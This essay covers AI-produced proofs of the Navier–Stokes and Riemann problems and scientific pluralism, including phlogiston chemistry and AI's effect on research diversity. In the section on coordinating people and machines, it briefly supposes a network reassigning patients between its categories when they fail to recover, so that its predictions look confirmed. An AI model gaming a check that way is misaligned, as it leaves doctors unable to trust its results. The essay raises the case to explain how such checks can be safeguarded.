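Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure (divided by its density), $\nu$ its viscosity and $f$ an outside force. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for showing either that smooth motion always stays smooth or that it can break down. It accepts an example of breakdown with a smooth outside force, which OpenAI claims to have found. The case without a force remains open.

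One can choose almost any motion $u$, put it into the Navier–Stokes equation and calculate the force needed to produce it. If the fluid's speed becomes infinite, that force normally does too. It is hard to find a motion for which the terms of the equation all grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inwards while becoming longer and thinner. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked together on the proof and finished it 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean.

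A non-specialist can picture the vortex, but Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who has worked on these equations, found the proof hard to understand, according to the economist Campante's *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper, so the computer did not check the argument that the paper's readers are learning. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

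OpenAI has also claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, rests on sound mathematics. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and outsiders could not check it because the company was withholding it while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The release contained 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no full proof written for people. A day later the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the files, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem was identical to the statement in Mathlib, and several checkers written in different programming languages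 had accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that it used only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). His check also covered a more general version of the hypothesis.

People understand part of the idea. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a new proof of an analogue of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, which counts the solutions of an equation using remainders, as with $a_p$. He built a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree $D$ can be zero $m$ times over at no more than $D/m$ points, so the equation has at most $D/m$ solutions. The method uses derivatives to count how many times the polynomial is zero at a point, but whole numbers have no suitable derivative. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude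 worked out how long the chain had to be. He warned that his account of Claude's part "might make zero sense" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*).

By early December, the Fields medallist James Maynard had said that no human yet fully understood the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had already posted a draft explaining its methods, so this may soon change.

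A proof that nobody understands is still useful. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those theorems no longer need the assumption. Other benefits depend on people understanding the argument. Before the certification, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone" (quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*). In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026) argues more generally that people cannot separate answers from reasons, because someone who lacks understanding does not know which questions to ask. Juhász disagrees with colleagues who would protect slow human work for its own sake, and argues in Proofs and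 Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should aim to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries.

### Sorting the results

| Result | Check | What people have made of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Restated in existing terms** | | |
| 48 multiplications | Anyone can multiply it out | Usable, but with no reason for the number |
| Unit distances | Mathematicians who saw it early | Others have built on it |
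| 67.2% of zeta zeros | Lean and two outside specialists | A concise version for experts |
| **New definitions that people learned** | | |
| Signatures of knots | Human proof | The natural slope |
| Murmurations | Human proof for modular forms | A pattern to look for elsewhere |
| **Checked but not understood** | | |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | Lean | A picture of the vortex, and a paper that does not match the code |
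| Riemann hypothesis | Lean and several independent checkers | A partial outline |

The first group supports convergent realism, at least on the surface, since the machines' results fit into existing mathematics. The new definitions extended human concepts without replacing any. It is too early to tell which view the last group supports. The sorting is provisional, because an explanation could move either result into another group.

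Alpöge's formal proof has Mathlib as its only direct dependency, so every new term in it is defined in Mathlib's vocabulary, which mathematicians already use. In principle, anyone could replace each new term with its definition until only familiar terms remained, so by Kuhn's standard nothing in the proof is untranslatable. "Phlogiston" can't be translated this way because its definitions lead back to other terms that modern chemistry lacks.

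Such a translation may be too long to be useful. Suppose a proof introduces 30 definitions, and each mentions the previous one twice. Written out in full, the last contains the starting term $2^{30}$ times, or more than a billion. A reader would do better to learn the 30 concepts as new ones, through examples and use. A machine could introduce a concept that can't be defined in existing terms by adopting a new axiom about a new basic term, but Lean lists the axioms each theorem depends on, so people would notice.

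### A human proof that most experts could not follow

Mathematicians have had similar trouble with each other's work. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages in all, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns sums $a + b = c$ of positive whole numbers with no common factor. Let $R$ be the product of the different primes that divide $a$, $b$ or $c$. Usually $R$ is larger than $c$, but for $5 + 27 = 32$, $R$ is $5 \times 3 \times 2 = 30$. The conjecture is that for any exponent $k$ above 1, only finitely many sums have $c > R^k$.

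Mochizuki's papers rely on a large vocabulary that he invented, and few mathematicians learned it. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing the work with him in Kyoto and concluded that one essential step had a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki answered that they had misunderstood the theory by treating some objects as identical when it keeps them distinct. A journal published by his own institute printed the papers in 2021, but most experts outside a small group did not accept the proof.

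Mochizuki's reply resembles Kuhn's account of a failed translation, in which outsiders restate a theory in their own terms and lose distinctions that the theory depends on. Scholze and Stix thought the distinctions made no difference to the proof. If they were right, people could not learn the key step because there was nothing in it to learn. Defenders of a machine's scientific theory could make the same reply to critics, and that reply would be just as hard to assess without a formal check. With the Riemann hypothesis, the community settled correctness in a day and can now look for an explanation knowing that there is something to explain.

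### Whether human training explains the results

A sceptic can object that systems trained on human mathematics are unlikely to produce anything but human mathematics, and much of the record supports this. In October 2025 OpenAI staff said that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's open problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that it had instead found existing papers. The mathematician Miller told Scientific American that one of OpenAI's ten results of August 2026, on packing balls in spaces of a thousand or more dimensions, depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016. Claude's work on the zeta function started from earlier human research, and Alpöge's started from Stepanov's work. OpenAI's agents could also consult a stored copy of the internet.

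People also chose the problems. A proof of a human conjecture has to begin and end with human concepts, and only the steps in between can use others, so even a thousand such proofs would not show that machines prefer human concepts. Choosing questions may matter as much as answering them. In Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a mathematician doubts that current AI models would have known to ask the questions that led to compressed sensing, which lets hospital scanners build an image from far fewer measurements.

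The fact that machines learn from human mathematics doesn't show that they can produce only familiar mathematics. Riemann also learned from other mathematicians and still invented new concepts. If human training guaranteed human concepts, one might expect experts to follow the Riemann proof more easily than they have. But a proof can be hard to follow without containing new concepts. Length alone makes the four-colour proof hard to follow, and automated proofs may be far longer than necessary.

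Mathematicians can find out which explanation is right by trying to shorten the Riemann proof. If Rubinstein and others reduce it to a readable argument in existing terms, the machine's contribution was mostly persistence. If it becomes short only after they introduce new definitions, those definitions will be good candidates for machine-discovered concepts that people have learned. The proof may also resist shortening. Twenty years after Appel and Haken, Neil Robertson and colleagues reduced their list of arrangements to 633, still far too many to check by hand.

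None of this would show what a system that had not learned human mathematics would find. AlphaProof learned partly by attempting proofs in Lean, much as AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, but it started from a language model trained on human text and worked on problems that people had written. A stricter experiment would give a system only axioms and let it choose its own questions and definitions. Minsky expected any such search to reach ordinary arithmetic first. Researchers could read the system's definitions to check whether it went on to define prime numbers or anything like the zeta function.

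## Scientific pluralism as a third answer

A machine that chose its own questions and definitions might build a successful science that never merged with ours. Convergent realists expect good theories of the same domain to come together eventually, so they would regard both sciences as unfinished. Kuhn thought a mature field normally works with one scheme until another replaces it. Scientific pluralists hold that several systems of concepts can each be good science of the same domain, that no single system is the goal, and that scientists can keep using them side by side.

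### Five kinds of pluralism

Pluralists disagree about what is plural. The philosopher John Dupré argues that there are many legitimate ways to classify things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) uses species as an example. Biologists can define a species of bird by which birds breed together. This definition fails for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing, and is little use for dinosaurs, whose breeding nobody can observe, so biologists define those species differently. Some pluralists still accept only groups that descend from a common ancestor. Dupré also accepts groupings that suit a cook or a fishing fleet. "Fish" leaves out the land animals that descend from fish, but it is a useful category for anyone who wants to know what lives in a lake.

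Nancy Cartwright thinks the laws of nature form a patchwork. Newton's laws describe a weight on a spring in a laboratory, shielded from disturbances, but she considers it an article of faith that they govern every object everywhere. One of her examples is a banknote blowing about a city square. A realist would answer that the air pushes the banknote with ordinary forces and the calculation is just too hard. Cartwright and the realist both expect predictions of its path to fail, so the failure doesn't favour either view. Stakenborg reached a similar picture of physics by studying singular limits.

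Sandra Mitchell emphasises partial models that scientists can combine. Social epidemiologists might explain poor health in a district by income and housing, while molecular epidemiologists might explain it by changes in cells. Mitchell calls such explanations compatible because they concern different levels of one complex system. She contrasts them with competing explanations, which scientists keep only until they find the right one.

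Michela Massimi defends perspectival realism, the view that scientists always describe the world from some historical and cultural vantage point, but the world does not depend on their vantage point. In her view, people can assess a claim from a perspective other than the one in which it was made, so a claim isn't true just because it meets one community's standards.

Hasok Chang turns pluralism into a recommendation. He wants scientists to develop several systems in every field, including promising ones that their predecessors dropped.

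These positions differ in how far they depart from realism. Complementary models can all be accurate, like several maps of one city. A contributor to *Pluralism Abstracts* notes that a pluralism of complementary models, such as Mitchell's, poses no challenge to combining what people know. Models that contradict each other are harder for a realist to accept. Physicists treat the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid to estimate the energy of fission, and as a set of particles in nearly independent orbits to explain why some nuclei are unusually stable. A nucleus cannot literally be both, so realists regard the two models as approximations to a deeper theory. Helen Longino, by contrast, thinks different approaches to human behaviour divide it up in ways that will never fit together.

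### Phlogiston as a second chemistry

Chang's main case is the dispute between Antoine Lavoisier, who explained burning by oxygen, and the chemists who explained it by phlogiston. The usual argument against phlogiston is that a metal gains weight when it turns into a calx (an oxide such as rust), which it should not do if it is only losing phlogiston. But *Water* (Chang, 2012) explains that Joseph Priestley and others had an answer, which was that the metal loses phlogiston and absorbs water. By 1784 Henry Cavendish also held that inflammable air (hydrogen) is water with too much phlogiston, and that dephlogisticated air (oxygen) is water with too little.

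One can check that this works. Hydrogen and oxygen combine in a ratio of about 1 to 8 by weight. Let $w$ be one gram of water and $\varphi$ some amount of weightless phlogiston. Cavendish's view then allows

$$\text{1 g of hydrogen} = w + \varphi, \qquad \text{8 g of oxygen} = 8w - \varphi,$$

and together they make $9w$, or nine grams of water.

| What the chemist sees | With oxygen | With phlogiston |
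|---|---|---|
| 1 g of hydrogen and 8 g of oxygen explode and leave 9 g of water | The two gases combine | Excess and lack of phlogiston cancel |
| A metal becomes a calx and gains 8 g | It takes up oxygen | It gives up phlogiston and takes up 8 g of water |
| The calx, heated in 1 g of hydrogen, becomes metal again and leaves 9 g of water | Oxygen leaves the calx and joins the hydrogen | Phlogiston enters the metal; the calx gives up 8 g of water, and 1 g is left from the gas |

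Any reaction that balances in Lavoisier's terms still balances after this substitution, so weighing could not distinguish the two accounts. Cavendish saw this, writing that adding dephlogisticated air to a body comes to "the same thing as depriving it of ...". He kept phlogiston because it explained the phenomena at least as well as Lavoisier's account did.

If the two chemistries differed only in this way, they would be two versions of one theory, like Newton's and Hamilton's mechanics. But phlogiston also explained things that oxygen did not. Chemists used it to explain the heat of a fire and why metals share properties such as shine and electrical conductivity. Lavoisier thought the heat of a fire came out of oxygen gas, a view that made it hard to explain why gunpowder burns without air. In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Chang cites research showing that many chemists used oxygen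 to account for weight and kept phlogiston for what we would call energy. This is his best evidence for pluralism, because each concept had its own use.

Chang concludes that chemists abandoned phlogiston too early. Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, objects that there was never a single phlogiston system to preserve. Richard Kirwan, for example, believed that inflammable and dephlogisticated air form water at high temperatures and fixed air (carbon dioxide) at low ones. He gave up phlogiston in 1791 because he knew of no clear experiment that produced fixed air in this way. Blumenthal and Ladyman (2017), in *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791*, also say that phlogiston theories multiplied rapidly from 1784. Klein (2014) argues that Lavoisier and his opponents shared a view of chemical substances and used the same quantitative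 methods, which would place their dispute within one tradition.

Chang replies that Lavoisier's followers also disagreed among themselves, and that resistance to them lasted longer than historians usually say. His list of 24 dissenters after Lavoisier's 1789 textbook includes three who had died by 1786, but the other 21 still show that the change was less sudden than its reputation suggests. Chang's recommendation also depends on the claim that chemistry would have advanced faster with two systems, which the list does not show.

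### What pluralists expect of machines

A pluralist expects a machine's concepts and ours to remain different even as both improve, with each better for some purposes. A convergent realist expects the difference to shrink, and a follower of Kuhn expects one set of concepts to replace the other. Equally accurate models of the same data, as in a Rashomon set, give pluralism only limited support, because they show that several sets of concepts can serve the same purpose equally well. A pluralist has the strongest reason to keep two sets when they serve different purposes.

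People can use both schemes even if they can't translate one into the other. The historian Peter Galison described "trading zones" in which scientists from different fields coordinate on particular tasks while disagreeing about much else. Coordination between people and machines has to let people check the machine's claims.

Suppose a network sorts patients with a lung disease into groups P and Q, which no doctor can define, and predicts that a certain drug helps group P. Doctors could have the network sort new patients, give the drug to a random half of each group and count recoveries. If 70 of 100 treated patients in P recover and only 50 of 100 untreated ones do, the gap is about three times the typical chance error. The doctors can check the claim this way without knowing what P is, as long as they have a reliable way to tell who belongs to P and an outcome they can recognise themselves.

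They also need to agree on what counts as a properly run test, which Priestley and Lavoisier sometimes did not. When they turned a calx back into metal without charcoal, Priestley held that a careful experimenter would always find some fixed air, and Lavoisier blamed any fixed air on contamination. Repeating the experiment couldn't settle this, because each judged the experimenter's care by the result. A network could cause the same problem if it moved patients from P to Q when they failed to recover, so the doctors should record the groups before treatment starts.

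Some claims connect two of the machine's own categories. The network might predict that patients in P usually have a condition R, which only the same network can detect. Doctors could confirm that the two labels occur together, but that might be a quirk of the network. They would need another way to detect R, such as a scan or a tissue sample. A second network would provide weaker evidence if it had learned from the same records. The more steps a machine takes between independent checks, the harder it is for people to find out which step went wrong, though formally checked proofs avoid this problem.

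### Relativism, immaturity and unequal power

Critics say that pluralism collapses into relativism, the view that no system is better than another except by its own standards. Chang answers that pluralists still judge systems, keeping those that put people in informative contact with reality and rejecting the rest, and that what happens in nature often contradicts people's expectations. This answer works well for forecasts, since whether a storm arrives doesn't depend on the forecaster's concepts, but less well when two systems have different aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the boundary between pluralism and relativism "contested and muddy", because sophisticated relativists also accept standards that hold within a context. It cites climate scepticism as a hard case, in which pluralists have to explain why some dissent isn't worth cultivating. In a doctoral thesis, Ross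 (2025) identifies a related weakness in Longino's and Chang's accounts, which both depend on separating approaches that conflict from those that are merely different.

Several systems may also coexist only while a science is young, and Chang's history of atomic chemistry can be read as an example. If an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom, the measured weights imply that water is HO, and if it weighs 16 times as much, they imply H₂O. Chemists could not find the atomic weight without assuming the formula, or the formula without assuming the atomic weight. Five systems of atomic chemistry, with different aims and methods, coexisted for much of the nineteenth century, and a consensus on H₂O emerged from their interaction. This history is a good argument for tolerating rival systems, but a convergent realist can accept it because the rivals ended in agreement.

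Pluralists can point to mature sciences that still use several schemes. Nuclear physics does, and fluid mechanics has several models of turbulence. Chang adds that the consensus on water was incomplete, because liquid water contains ions and its molecules continually break and remake their connections. These examples show that scientists continue to need several descriptions, but leave open whether a single theory underlies them. Some pluralists prefer to argue case by case without taking a view on that question, an approach the encyclopedia calls "metaphysical abstinence".

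Unequal power is a more serious problem for pluralism about people and machines. Priestley and Lavoisier could each reproduce most of what the other did. A machine that predicted better than people on every question would leave human concepts with no scientific advantage, and people tend to adopt the methods of a stronger player, as professional Go players did after 2017. Weaker schemes can survive if they take less work to use, as Newton's mechanics does in bridge design. People would probably also keep concepts they need for teaching, setting goals and checking the machine. But a scheme that survives as a convenience is a poor example of pluralism, since everyone agrees that another scheme is better science.

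Feyerabend's reason for keeping rival theories doesn't require them to be equally successful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought scientists should welcome incommensurable alternatives to an established view because they may be needed to show that it should be replaced. In his example of Brownian motion, physicists needed the atomic theory to know what to measure before they could show that the older thermodynamics was wrong. Similarly, human concepts might suggest a test that a machine would never come up with. The example only partly supports this, because the atomic theory was the better theory. A weaker rival is less likely to expose a fault, so the most useful challenge to one machine's science might come from another machine with different concepts.

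Such machines would at least make Chang's recommendation easier to follow. Few chemists would spend a career on phlogiston, but a research group could let programs develop the theory for a month and see whether it led to any new experiments.

### Whether AI is narrowing science

Incentives currently work against pluralism. In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warned in *Nature* that AI tools could produce scientific monocultures, in which the questions and methods that suit AI crowd out the others. Scientists might then believe they were exploring every testable hypothesis while exploring only those their tools could handle.

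Hao, Xu and colleagues made the largest later measurement in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, using a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41.3 million papers. The papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover physics and five other natural and medical sciences, according to Physics World. The model scored 0.875 out of 1 against experts' labels, on a measure that counts both missed papers and papers wrongly identified as relying on AI. The University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* summarises the results.

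| Measure | Associated with using AI |
|---|---|
| Papers per scientist | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations per scientist | 4.85 times as many |
| Time to become a research leader | 1.4 years shorter |
| Range of topics studied | 4.63% smaller |
| Engagement between scientists | 22% lower |

Individual scientists therefore have good reason to use AI even if their field becomes narrower. The comparison doesn't establish that AI caused all of this, because ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, and AI is easier to apply to topics that already have plenty of data. An earlier version of the paper, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), found that subfields with more varied topics had at least as much scholarly impact as narrower ones.

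*When AI Meets Science* (2026) separated papers that use AI as a method from papers that only mention it, and checked the sorting against 911 hand-coded abstracts. It found that AI use grew exponentially after 2015, but mostly in a few topics closely tied to computer science and conventional statistics. It also found that journals retracted AI-supported papers substantially more often. The paper concludes that AI has changed ways of knowing very little, which agrees with Messeri and Crockett's warning.

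Both studies mostly describe AI as a tool for analysing data. They measure topics, which are only a rough guide to concepts because laboratories can study the same topic with incompatible categories or use the same method across many topics. To measure diversity as a pluralist understands it, researchers would have to compare the variables and categories that papers use.

The newest systems might widen the search. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) cite Feyerabend and warn that systems trained on the same texts may converge on the same methods, and that AI reviewers may favor proposals that resemble past work. They still expect groups of cooperating AI agents to examine many more hypotheses than people can. Their evidence includes Denario, a system that some of them built. In a controlled demonstration, it identified the hidden symmetries that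 keep certain alternative theories of gravity free of a kind of instability. But researchers had posed the problem, and symmetry is already a central concept in human physics.
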